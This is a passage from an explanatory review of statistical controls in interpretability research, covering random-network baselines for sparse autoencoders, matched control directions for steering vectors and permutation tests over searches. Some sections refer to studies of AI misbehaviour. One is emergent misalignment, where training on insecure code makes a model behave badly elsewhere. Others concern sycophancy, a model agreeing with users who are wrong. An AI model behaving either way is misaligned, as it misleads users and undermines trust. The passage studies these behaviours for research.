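The editing test uses the SAE to copy feature values from "Tokyo" into a statement such as "Paris is in France". The aim is to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer about the language spoken there stays French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score about 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, or roughly 0.5 overall. On this scale, the fully frozen decoder's 0.554 is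 not much better than doing nothing, and only the soft-frozen decoder really matches the trained SAE.

A soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions, but training can still turn them a long way towards useful features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 starting directions having a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given true feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This shows that the decoder can't represent the feature exactly, but it can still align with it partially. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction at right angles to r. Two random directions in this space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could therefore raise a decoder direction's cosine with a useful feature from 0.02 to about 0.6 while staying within the 0.8 limit. Even the 0.95 limit allows a cosine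 of about 0.3.

This may explain why editing falls off so sharply between the 0.95 limit and full freezing. A small amount of learning seems to produce most of the effect, which is different from random directions doing as well as learned ones.

The trained SAEs also beat the frozen ones more often than the word "match" suggests. With three training runs for each version, they were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But many of the gaps are small, and it is fair to ask why an SAE that has hardly learned its directions comes so close. The researchers describe their work as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, and they make a strong case for that critique. By November 2026 other studies were using similar baselines, including *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), on satellite data, and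 *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), on images.

### What a tie means

When a trained network and a random one get the same score, this is strong evidence that the signal is absent only if the test had enough power to detect it. The same is true of a failed replication.

Sometimes the trained and random networks both contain a real signal. The random BERT copies carried information about sentiment, and the random Pythia features did respond to particular words. Heap and colleagues suggest that an SAE on a random network might accurately capture what little the network does, which is to pass on the structure of its input. In that case, a tie between the trained and random networks is evidence against the claim that training produced the signal, but not against the signal's existence.

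The score may also not be sensitive enough to detect a difference. At layer 19 of Gemma, for example, the fully trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 on causal editing, and its frozen versions scored between 0.491 and 0.509. If an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, none of these SAEs achieved much, and their similar scores are little evidence of whether the trained one had learned better features.

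Some metrics do not directly measure the part that the researcher randomised. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) notes that sparse probing uses only the encoder, so an SAE whose decoder was scrambled after training would get the same score as the original. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, the frozen decoder was present during training, so it could affect the encoder indirectly. But the encoder could still learn which texts should activate which feature, which is all that sparse probing measures. Freezing the encoder is a fairer test for this metric, and it lowered the score from 0.72 to 0.64.

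Two studies from 2026 suggest that sharper metrics can separate a trained network's features from a random network's. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-2, an older language model, and again found that features from a random network could get high interpretability scores. The researchers also trained several SAEs on the same network from different random starts and checked which features reappeared. Features from the random network did not, so the researchers propose this kind of stability as an additional test. It can't replace the others, because a feature could reappear in every run and still track only a common word.

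*SAE-Audit* (2026) compared the features of a trained SAE with a dictionary of random directions, using a language model's activations on descriptions of clinical trials. In one test, the researchers named each feature, wrote new passages to fit the name, and checked whether the feature was active on them. This test didn't separate the two dictionaries, because the random directions were active on many passages whether or not the name fit. When the researchers used passages written for some other feature's name, the random directions and the network's own neurons were still active on 36–66% of them, compared with 2–4% for the SAE features. In a stricter test, the name had to distinguish passages that activated the feature from passages that didn't. On this test, the SAE features scored 46% and the random directions 20%.

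The random directions in this study had no trained parts, so they were an easier baseline to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen decoder. Nobody seems to have tested the study's result against that stricter baseline.

### When random weights make a bad null

So far the trouble has been that random networks score too well. For some claims they can't give a meaningful score at all.

A language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly on unrelated subjects. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) measured whether the first step of such training already pushes the model towards bad answers elsewhere. The measurement uses gradients, which describe how a small change to each weight would affect the model's preference for a bad answer over a good one.

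Nadaf considered randomising the weights as a null and rejected it. Gradients in a random network are orders of magnitude larger, so a statistic calculated there "would report the numerics of a broken network".

The argument about size is only partly convincing, because Nadaf also reports the cosine between the training step and the gradient, which doesn't depend on the size of either. But the second half of the sentence is convincing on its own. A random network doesn't systematically favour good answers over bad ones, so there is no such preference for the training step to shift.

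The same difficulty affects most claims that a direction changes behaviour. In Aamir and Bin Adil's capitulation study, for example, a random network would have given no correct answers to abandon. Heap and colleagues had the same problem with a metric that measures how much worse a model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. Their random models already predicted text so badly that the comparison was meaningless. Even so, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which some causal methods produced neat explanations of random networks.

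Nadaf used other controls instead, and the result depended heavily on which one. The first step of training on insecure code had a cosine of 0.0194 with the gradient, nearly 7,000 times the 0.000003 for a random change to the weights. But harmless chat gave 0.0235, and the insecure code with its prompts and answers mismatched gave 0.0317, so any real text would apparently have scored higher than the random change. Nadaf therefore relies on a much closer comparison, the same code presented as teaching material, which gave 0.0179. The difference is small but consistent across questions.

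Even where random networks give a usable score, they differ from trained ones in many ways unrelated to the claim. Training changes the size of the weights, how many units are active and how the activations spread out, and any of these differences could make the trained network stand out. Heap and colleagues controlled for weight size by matching the mean and variance of the trained weights. On their standard measures, these models were closer to the trained ones than untrained models were, especially at larger sizes.

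*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) examines why trained and random layers differ in how well their input can be recovered. The researchers built random layers that shared one or two properties with the trained ones, such as the share of active units or the settings that normalise the activations, and checked which matches removed at least half of the squared gap in recoverability. Because they tried eight candidates for each model, they treat a successful match as consistent with an explanation, not as proof of it.

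Matching more properties has its own risk, because the null can end up scoring close to the maximum. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes a test that used random directions drawn to match the spread of a model's activations. The score measured, from 0 to 1, how much of a direction lay within a subspace that the researchers associated with moral judgement. In the OLMo-3 model, 95% of the random directions scored below 0.26, which left plenty of room for a real signal to score higher. In a Qwen model, 95% scored below 0.92. A few very large activations dominated the spread there, so nearly every random direction pointed the same way and a real signal had almost no room to score higher.

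## How closely a control may resemble the signal it tests

A random network usually has no behaviour to steer, so researchers who claim that a direction changes behaviour tend to keep the trained network and add other vectors to the same activations in place of that direction, to see whether they work as well. The result depends on which vectors they pick. A useful direction will usually outperform vectors that have nothing in common with it, but a vector built in almost the same way may contain some of the signal it is supposed to lack.

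*SteerCheck*, from August 2026, measured both problems. Its main test case was a direction in the language model Qwen3-14B for resisting sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

### From pairs of examples to a direction

The researchers built the direction by contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common method that starts from pairs of examples. One member of each pair shows the behaviour and the other shows its opposite. If h(x) is the activation vector at the last token of example x, each pair gives a difference:

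dᵢ = h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻)

The steering direction v is the average of these differences, scaled to length 1. To steer the model, the researchers added c·v to the activations at layer 28 for every token after the prompt, where c sets the strength.

Averaging should cancel whatever varies from pair to pair and keep what the pairs share, which may include more than the researcher wants. In this data set the non-sycophantic answer always began with "No" and the sycophantic one with "Yes", so the direction could partly represent the word "No".

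The score was the change in the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer, measured in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). Steering raised this preference by an average of 4.23 logits over 128 test items. For a single item, a rise of that size multiplies the odds of the non-sycophantic answer by about 69.

### Giving every direction the same dose

For a fair comparison, a control direction should be as strong as the real one. Researchers often give the two vectors the same length, but models are more sensitive to some directions than to others. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that directions drawn to match the spread of real activations changed the model's output more than directions drawn uniformly from all orientations. A uniformly drawn control can therefore have too little effect to be a demanding test, even when it has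 the same length as the real direction.

*SteerCheck* instead matched directions on how much they disturbed the model's output on unrelated prompts. The measure was KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the possible next tokens:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. If the unsteered model gives two tokens a 50% chance each and the steered model gives them 71% and 29%, the KL divergence is about 0.097. For every direction, the researchers searched for the strength c that produced an average KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11 on neutral prompts, without using the sycophancy scores.

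For small interventions, the average KL is approximately:

κ ≈ ½c² vᵀFv

Here F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how strongly the output responds when the activations move in a given direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, the first gets half the coefficient. Both directions then disturb the output equally, but they still differ in how much of that disturbance affects the behaviour of interest.

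Ablation can also change the activations by different amounts for the real direction and its controls. *What Would Falsify It?* tested whether a direction for a cue in the prompt influenced a model's explanation of its answer. One model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when the researchers replaced the part of the activations along that direction. But the edit along the real direction was about three times as large as one control's and twelve times as large as the other's, which might explain the pass.

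### Three families of control directions

The *SteerCheck* researchers drew 320 control directions from each of three families. The first consists of random directions:

v = z/‖z‖, where each number in z is an independent draw from a normal distribution

The second stays inside the main activation subspace, the eight directions along which the activations vary most. With those directions as the columns of U and eight random numbers in a, the formula is:

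v = Ua/‖Ua‖

The third repeats the CAA construction with random signs:

v = (1/n) Σ εᵢdᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability

A minus sign swaps the labels within a pair. This control keeps the examples, activations and averaging the same, and is meant to break only the consistent link between labels and activations. It is the closest of the three to a matched control, and the researchers named it in advance as the strongest.

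| Control family | 95th percentile of effect | Draws above the real effect (4.23) | Adjusted p | Spread (s.d.) of cosine with real direction | Cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.00935 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Signs flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.01558 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The threshold was 0.01 after correcting for comparing three families, so the real direction beat the first two families but not the third.

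The direction failed narrowly. If two flipped draws had exceeded the real effect instead of four, the p-value would have been 3/321, or 0.0093, and the direction would have passed. The 95th percentiles are more informative than the pass-or-fail results. The real direction's effect was nearly twice the 95th percentile for random directions, but only 3% above the 95th percentile for sign-flipped ones.

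### Why flipped directions keep the signal

The last two columns of the table help explain this. The random directions were nearly at right angles to the real one, as expected in a space with thousands of dimensions. The flipped directions' cosines with the real one varied widely between −1 and 1. The four flipped draws that beat the real direction had cosines of 0.80, 0.86, 0.87 and 0.93 with it, so they were close to copies of the signal.

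The researchers call this alignment leakage. To see where it comes from, let u be the real direction, and let pᵢ = dᵢ·u be the component of pair i's difference along u. We need the typical size of a flipped vector's component along u and the typical length of the whole flipped vector.

The part along u is (1/n) Σ εᵢpᵢ. It averages zero over many draws because each sign is equally likely to be plus or minus. Its standard deviation is rms(pᵢ)/√n, where rms(pᵢ) is the root mean square, or the square root of the average pᵢ².

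The length of the whole flipped vector follows the same pattern. When we square it, the cross terms between different pairs tend to cancel because the pairs' signs are independent, leaving a typical length of rms(‖dᵢ‖)/√n.

The cosine is the first quantity divided by the second, so √n cancels:

spread of the cosine ≈ A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

For the sycophancy direction, this predicts a spread of 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. The number of pairs doesn't appear in A, so collecting more pairs won't by itself reduce the leakage. More pairs shrink the leftover signal and the rest of the flipped vector at the same rate.

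As an extreme case, suppose 100 pairs all have exactly the same difference d. A draw with 55 plus signs and 45 minus signs gives 0.1d, which is the real direction at a tenth of its length. Matching on KL then restores it to full strength. Nearly half of all draws would tie with the real direction, so a perfectly consistent signal would get a p-value of nearly 0.5.

This doesn't happen in an ordinary sign-flip test, where the shrinkage is the evidence. *Multiple testing* (2026) gives a maize example in which six signs produce 64 versions of the data. If six pairs of plants all differed in height by 2 cm, the real average would be 2 cm, and only one of the 64 versions would match it. Rescaling every version to the same strength removes that evidence.

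The researchers also computed A for three sets of pairs at seven layers each, all in two related series of Qwen models. The spread of the cosine ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it well, with a correlation of 0.979. Leakage may well be worst for the behaviours that are easiest to steer, because A rises when the individual differences point the same way as their average. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours in a Llama 2 model and found that steering worked better when the differences agreed in this way.

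### What leakage does to the test

The sign-flip test remains valid despite leakage. It relies on exchangeability, here meaning that without a signal, each pair's difference is as likely to point one way as the other. Dobriban (2021), in *Consistency of invariance-based randomization tests*, shows that this symmetry is enough to control false positives for any fixed scoring method. But flipping a real signal adds noise to the null ensemble, so a signal must be stronger for the test to detect it.

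So leakage makes a test more likely to miss a real signal. The unequal numbers of word pairs in the Genesis experiment were a problem with exchangeability, and a problem of that kind can make a test detect a signal that isn't there.

Exchangeability was not guaranteed in the sycophancy test either. One kind of answer always began with "No", so the differences would have had something in common even if the model had no direction for sycophancy. A pass could have reflected the difference between "No" and "Yes" rather than sycophancy. The failure means only that the direction built from correct labels did not clearly outperform directions built from partly wrong labels, some of which were almost the same direction. It does not show that the direction is no better than noise.

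### Effect against alignment

The researchers had measured the effect of all 960 controls, so they could also examine how the effect changed with alignment to the real direction. The table groups the controls from all three families by their cosine with that direction.

| Average cosine with real direction | Controls | Average effect | Share of real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | 31 | −3.40 | −80% |
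| −0.49 | 60 | −0.70 | −17% |
| −0.12 | 102 | 1.09 | 26% |
| 0.00 | 374 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 53 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 82 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 63 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.69 | 55 | 3.84 | 91% |
| 0.90 | 26 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1.00 (real direction) | – | 4.23 | 100% |

The random family alone averaged 1.12, or 26.5% of the real effect. This is surprising because a random direction is as likely as its opposite, so the average would be about zero if reversing a push reversed its effect. Disturbing the model in almost any direction seems to have moved it away from the sycophantic answer, perhaps by weakening a preference it already had.

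Reversing the real direction changed the score by −3.90, so the direction did more than disturb the model. But directions whose cosine with it was only about 0.30 produced 73% of its effect. They averaged 3.07, while the best of the 320 random directions reached 2.78. Many quite different directions would therefore pass a random-direction test, so passing is weak evidence that a researcher has found the one direction that matters.

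Matching on KL may partly explain why the profile is so flat at high cosines. Suppose a control mixes the real direction with another to which the model barely responds. The mixture disturbs unrelated prompts less, so the search gives it a larger coefficient, which restores much of the real direction's strength. If the second direction had no effect at all, every mixture with a positive cosine would have the real direction's full effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that adding a random perpendicular vector made a negligible difference to steering for formality, politeness and sentiment.

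The profile comes from one behaviour, one layer and one model, and the researchers made it after seeing the main results. They also did not assign the cosines experimentally, so the families in each row may differ in other ways. They say the most important open question is whether the profile transfers to other settings.

### Loose and close controls elsewhere

Random directions are still a common control. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (November 2026) studied a direction that makes models decline to answer. Random directions, whose cosines with that direction were about 0 ± 0.02, produced no clear change, and the paper concludes that the effect comes from the direction's "specific orientation". The control makes a generic disturbance an unlikely explanation, at least in the single run reported. It doesn't show what effect a direction with a cosine of 0.3 with the studied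 direction would have had.

A control that more closely resembles the signal can reverse a test's conclusion. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered models with function vectors, which represent a task. In Qwen, the vector for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction of equal length and between 0.612 and 0.665 for three structured comparison directions. The random control alone would have suggested that the effect was specific to the target vector. In Llama, the target vector scored 0.824 and no comparison direction exceeded 0.085, so a target vector can outscore close controls.

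*What Would Falsify It?* reports a similar reversal in Llama-3.2-3B. Ablating the cue direction had a larger effect than ablating a random direction with typical activation geometry, but ablating a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the cue direction's effect. The cue and scrambled-label edits were similar in size, so a difference in size doesn't explain the overlap.

Sometimes a signal's effect does not clearly exceed that of even a loose control. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models used to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. For one of them, CheXOne, every selected steering vector had an effect within or near the range produced by 20 random vectors.

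*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) provides the most favourable recent evidence for CAA. Across seven behaviours in four models, the real directions substantially outperformed controls matched on length, matched on KL, or built from shuffled labels. That is good evidence that the effects do not come from a generic disturbance. But beating the average shuffled-label control would not be enough. If the shuffling swaps labels within pairs, a direction and its opposite are equally likely, so near-copies of the signal and of its reverse will roughly cancel in the average. The harder comparison is with the upper tail of the shuffled directions, where the near-copies of the signal are.

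### Could the test have detected a signal?

To check that a real signal could pass the test, *SteerCheck* applied it to two further behaviours in Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 999 draws per control family. The researchers expected the direction for continuing English text in French to pass, and it passed every part of the test in both models. The direction for making text less toxic, a harder comparison, passed only in DeepSeek.

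These passes are weaker evidence than they seem. The sign-flipped controls used exactly eight plus signs and eight minus signs in every block of 16 pairs, which cancels much of what the pairs have in common. This probably made them easier to beat than the independent flips in the sycophancy test. Balanced flips also don't form a group, so Hemerik and Goeman's proof that a permutation test is valid does not cover them.

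The three passes also depended on almost perfect exchangeability. *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) describes a sensitivity analysis in which researchers let the odds within a matched set differ by a factor of up to Γ and compute the worst-case p-value. None of the three still passed at Γ = 1.10, which for a pair means that one orientation could have a probability of 52.4% instead of 50%.

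A more precise way to measure a test's power is to plant a signal of known strength. The researchers first found the gradient of the sycophancy score, g, which is the direction in which a small push raises the score fastest. They then built directions with a chosen cosine t to it:

v(t) ∝ t·g + √(1 − t²)·w

Both g and w have length 1, and w is random but perpendicular to g. Planted directions with t = 0.20 raised the score by 4.27 and beat the 95th percentile of all three control families. Those with t = 0.15 raised it by 3.94 and did not. The real direction's cosine with the gradient was 0.154, close to the t = 0.15 level that the test missed. Against random directions alone, a cosine between 0.05 and 0.07 was enough to beat every draw. These limits are rough because the planted directions were tested against only 100 draws per family, with a looser threshold than in the main test. Still,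 they suggest that a signal had to be two or three times as well aligned with the gradient to beat the close control as to beat random directions.

The full test also included the seventh-lowest effect among the 128 items, to check that a good average did not hide serious failures. The real direction failed this requirement against all three families. Its value was −1.50, so steering moved at least seven items substantially the wrong way. This is a weakness in the direction, but nobody knows how strong a signal must be to pass this part of the test, because the planted directions calibrated only the average. The adjusted p-values of 0.79 to 0.97 therefore do not establish the claim, but they are also not evidence that the direction has no specific effect.

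Planted signals have exposed similar limits in other studies. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) added a known signal to its measurements at several strengths and reran the whole analysis each time. Detection became reliable only when the signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the one in the real measurements, so the study's negative result can't exclude weaker signals. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* tested known moral directions at the token where OLMo-3 decides whether to refuse a request. They scored below chance, between 0.40 and 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. A low score on this test therefore can't show that a signal is absent.

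Planting a signal can also strengthen a negative result. Nadaf found that, in every direction of interest, a measure of loss grew with the square of the distance moved, an exponent of 2. The method measured an exponent of 4.00 for a planted direction with fourth-power growth, so it would have detected an exception of that kind.

### Controls for a rival explanation

An ideal control resembles the real direction in everything except the claimed meaning. Xu and Sun (2026) came close to this in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and a second in the same way for utilitarianism, which judges an act by the welfare it produces. They used each vector as the control for the other in three language models, and another model scored every answer for both frameworks from 0 to 1.

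Asking for a framework in the prompt raised that framework's score and lowered the other's, for a combined shift of 0.75 to 1 point. The two vectors had nearly the same effect on both scores, differing by at most a few hundredths of a point. An equivalence test put the difference below 1/12, the smallest that Xu and Sun counted as useful. Most of each vector represented a general request to apply some ethical framework, and only 5–8% of its squared length distinguished one framework from the other.

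The steering effects in the main experiment were small, so the ethics vectors had little chance to differ. But even at much higher strengths, they moved both scores the same way. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built by the same method, moved the model towards their own tones. Controls that use random directions or flipped signs would not reveal the problem with the ethics vectors, because a request to apply some framework is a real and consistent signal, even though it is not the one the vectors are named after.

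*SteerCheck* applied the same idea to the prompts instead of the vectors. For each of 64 facts, it used one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. A direction that corrects errors should help in the first case and do no harm in the second. Across two models and two ways of scoring answers, all four combinations improved when the user was wrong, but three got worse when the user was right. This suggests that the direction partly made the models disagree with whatever the user said. In free answers rated by three people, however, DeepSeek stated the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, with no loss for users who were right. Qwen hardly improved, although it was the model whose choice scores had passed the two-sided check.

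## Counting every layer, feature and direction that was tried

Researchers usually search across many layers, features, directions and settings and report the best result. A null test is then fair only if it runs the same search on every shuffled or randomised version and records the best result from each. The Genesis test did not meet this condition, because nobody chose new appellations to suit each shuffle of the dates. Searches inside a neural network are easier to repeat because a program usually runs them.

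### The best of 520 tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of a search that wasn't corrected for the number of tests. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights. At each layer, they took the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and tested whether each one correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at the 0.05 level, even though the network was untrained.

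Suppose an analyst does the same with 20 components at each of 26 layers. That makes 520 tests, of which 26 should pass 0.05 by chance if there is no signal. The fact that the best of them passes is therefore no evidence at all. The maximum-statistic method compares it with other winners of the same search:

1. Score all 520 combinations of layer and component with the real labels, and keep only the highest score.
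2. Shuffle the labels, score all 520 combinations with the same shuffled labels, and again keep only the highest score.
3. Repeat the second step until there are 99 null maxima.
4. Rank the real maximum among all 100.

If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real maximum is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, however many tests went into it. If it ranks first, p is 1/100.

A Bonferroni correction would instead multiply each p-value by 520. With B shuffles, the corrected value can't be lower than 520/(B + 1), so it takes at least 10,399 shuffles to reach 0.05. That number may be practical for shuffling labels, but it is a lot of networks to randomise.

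The maximum also accounts for overlap between the tests. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a lucky match at layer 12 will often appear at layer 13 too. If all 26 layers were identical, the analyst would have run only 20 distinct tests. Each shuffle would also have only 20 distinct chances of a high score, so the null maxima would reflect the overlap, whereas a Bonferroni correction would still multiply the p-value by 520.

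The method works best when all the scores are on a similar scale. If one noisy component often reaches 0.5 by chance while the others rarely exceed 0.2, the noisy one will produce most of the null maxima, and the test will miss a real signal that scores 0.4 in another component.

Both methods guard against even one false positive, which can be too strict when the analyst expects many real signals. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction allows some false positives but limits their expected share of the findings. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most k × 0.05/520, and passes the k smallest. *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models* (2026) uses this correction to account for testing several layers. The correction still requires many shuffles. With 99 shuffles for each test, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, so nothing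 passes unless at least 104 of the 520 tests reach it.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still lists methods for screening thousands of neurons among the things that statisticians could develop for interpretability.

### A search through 32,000 features

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* used a maximum-statistic permutation test over about 32,000 SAE features. The real score of 31.55 was higher than the score from any of the 200 shuffles. A Bonferroni correction would have needed about 640,000 shuffles.

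The researchers gave Qwen3-1.7B 20 introspective prompts, such as "what fascinates you?", and 20 practical ones, such as requests for recipes, and collected 100 answers to each. The test compared the two groups of answers. In 95% of the shuffles, the largest difference in any feature's average activation was between 0.60 and 3.34.

The feature that the researchers went on to study most closely responds to philosophy of mind and had a difference of 11.87, lower than the 31.55 scored by another feature. They correctly point out that choosing a lower-scoring feature doesn't make the test invalid. The null maxima can also be used to judge any single feature, because a feature with no real link to the labels would have to beat the best of 32,000 features scored with shuffled labels. A difference of 11.87 is impressive by that standard too.

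A more serious problem is that they shuffled individual answers, even though the 100 answers to one prompt resemble one another. When a shuffle spreads the soup recipes evenly over both groups, a feature that responds to soup has little effect on the difference between them. Shuffling whole prompts would keep the recipes together and produce larger null maxima. They acknowledge that answers to the same prompt aren't independent, and they resample whole prompts for some confidence intervals, but they don't describe doing so for this test. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) handles a similar problem by shuffling labels only within layers, because attention heads in the same layer share inputs.

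The real score would probably still stand out if whole prompts were shuffled, since very few ways of dividing 40 prompts come close to separating the introspective from the practical. But the researchers kept introspective answers only if they contained words such as "consciousness", and practical answers only if they didn't, so any feature that responds to those words was almost bound to differ between the groups. The test properly accounts for the search over features, but it only rules out luck, which hardly anyone would have thought explained the difference.

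### Searches that the null repeats only in part

*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) shows how the p-value changes as the null accounts for more of the search. The researchers used ablation to select four attention heads in the language model Gemma 4 31B. All four ranked in the top 38 of 192 heads by text-copying score. If the selection were unrelated to the scores, the probability of this would be about 0.0013.

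They had fixed the cutoff of 38 in advance, but a sceptic might suspect that other cutoffs, or other scores, had been available. So they let each of 10,000 shuffles choose the best of three cutoffs, which raised the p-value to 0.0037. Letting each shuffle also choose the best of three scores raised it to 0.0133. The result is ten times weaker than the original figure but still below 0.05. (Oddly, the choice of score made no difference when there was only one cutoff, although it more than tripled the p-value when there were three.)

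The cutoff doesn't look tuned either. A cutoff of 31 would have given a p-value of 0.00057, lower than the published one. A cutoff of 20 would have included only two of the four heads and given 0.055.

Researchers sometimes save time by not repeating the whole search in each shuffle. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) used language-model representations to predict activity in the human brain. The researchers tuned a setting of the method on the real labels and reused that value in all 1,000 shuffles. This favours the real data, because each shuffle might have done better with its own value. The advantage is probably small here, since shuffled labels leave little to predict at any setting. It would matter much more if the tuned choice were a direction built from the labels.

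### Rebuilding an axis for every shuffle

Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) built such a direction in *The Granularity Axis*. They had language models play 75 social roles, sorted into five levels, from individuals such as a worried parent to global figures such as the president of the World Bank. They averaged the activations for each role into one vector. The axis is the average vector for the top two levels minus the average for the bottom two.

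In Qwen3-8B, the roles' positions along this axis had a rank correlation of 0.947 with their levels, where 1 is perfect agreement. But much of that could come from how the researchers built the axis. An axis that only sorted the roles into the bottom 30, middle 15 and top 30, with random order within each group, would have a correlation of about 0.88.

Qin and colleagues tried four null ensembles of 20,000 runs each. The table gives the p-values for the order of the roles and for how closely the axis aligns with the first principal component of the 75 role vectors.

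| What each run did | Order, Qwen | Order, Llama | Alignment, Qwen | Alignment, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the real axis and shuffled the levels | 1/20,001 | 1/20,001 | – | – |
| Shuffled the levels and rebuilt the axis | 0.1310 | 0.0710 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 |
| Shuffled only the top and bottom roles and rebuilt the axis | 0.1541 | 0.0896 | 0.0026 | 0.0016 |
| Built an axis from 30 random roles against 30 others | 0.1315 | 0.0722 | 0.0014 | 0.0011 |

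The first row breaks the rule because the axis was built using the real levels but not the shuffled ones. When every run rebuilds the axis, the evidence for the order is no longer significant, while the evidence for the alignment remains strong. Qin and colleagues disclose the weaker result and explain that the rebuilt tests account for how the axis was built.

The researchers appear to have scored the axes in the second row against the real levels. They could only have scored the random axes in the last row that way, because those axes have no five levels of their own, and the p-values in the two rows are almost identical. This seems a better reading of the results than the obvious one, that the order may be an artefact of building the axis from the labels.

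Shuffled levels also seem unlikely to have produced correlations as high as 0.947. In Qwen, 53% of the variation among the roles lies along the first principal component, so a role's position on almost any axis built from these vectors will depend mainly on that component, which is unrelated to the shuffled levels.

If this is right, the 0.1310 means that 13% of axes built from arbitrary groups of roles ordered the real levels as well as the purpose-built axis did. This suggests that the order is prominent enough that researchers could have found it with the wrong labels, not that it is luck.

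A full rerun would build an axis from each set of shuffled levels and score it against those same levels. It would be simpler to measure the order along the first principal component. Because researchers can find that component without labels, they could fairly hold it fixed while shuffling the levels. In Qwen, the real axis has a cosine of 0.972 with the first principal component, so the order along the component is probably almost as good as along the real axis.

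However, none of the four tests found a significant gap between the top two levels in either model, not even the lenient test with the fixed axis.

### A percentile and a p-value that disagree

Researchers can misread a result even when the null ensemble is good. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) found two directions in Qwen2.5-7B, one for whether a moral question appeals to rules or to consequences, and one for whether the judgement is permissive. If the model handles the two separately, the order in which they are added should matter little. Shi added them at two layers in both orders, and the results differed by an average of 0.719 over 30 examples.

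For comparison, 100 pairs of random directions had an average difference of 0.915, with a standard deviation of 0.134. Shi reports that the real pair fell at the 8th percentile of the random pairs, and also reports t = −4.20 and p < 0.0001.

These can't both describe how unusual the real pair is. If eight of the 100 random pairs had a difference at least as small, the permutation p-value is (1 + 8)/(100 + 1), or about 0.09. The real pair's 0.719 is 1.46 standard deviations below the random pairs' average, which gives a similar one-sided p-value of about 0.07 if the random differences are treated as normally distributed. With 100 random pairs, the permutation p-value could not have been lower than 1/101.

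Shi doesn't name the test behind the t-value. It may be a t-test across the 30 examples, which would measure how precisely Shi estimated the real pair's average. But measuring that average precisely doesn't make it unusual among random pairs. If Shi measured the random pairs just as precisely, roughly half of them would also differ "significantly" from the random average. This test therefore gives only weak evidence that the two directions are unusually independent.

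Shi's main steering result has a smaller null ensemble, with only two random directions. At one strength, the rule-or-consequence direction shifted the model's judgements by 1.715 on average, compared with 0.778 and 0.640 for the random directions. The difference is large, but with so few random directions the permutation p-value can't be lower than 1/3.

### Choices that a program can't repeat

A program can repeat the search over 26 layers for each shuffle, but it can't repeat a researcher's decision to study social roles instead of formality, drop a set of prompts that didn't work, or describe the result as "granularity" after seeing which roles ranked highest. Like Havlin's choice of appellations, these choices stay the same throughout the null ensemble.

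One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends it, noting that psychologists adopted it after many published findings in their field failed to replicate.

*Steering grids* shows how preregistration can work against a researcher's own finding. One feature seemed to represent the model's disclaimers about being an AI, but at a higher steering strength the model wrote about contemplation instead. The researchers preregistered a rule for detecting such switches and applied it to the 50 top-ranked features, generating 12,000 texts. The rule flagged one feature, which they rejected on inspection, and missed the original example. Without preregistration, they could easily have adjusted the rule until it caught the feature they already knew about. Instead, they reported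 the failure and gave no estimate of how common such switches are.

Preregistration also leaves open any choice that the plan doesn't mention, as the first list of rabbis did with the second list's appellations.

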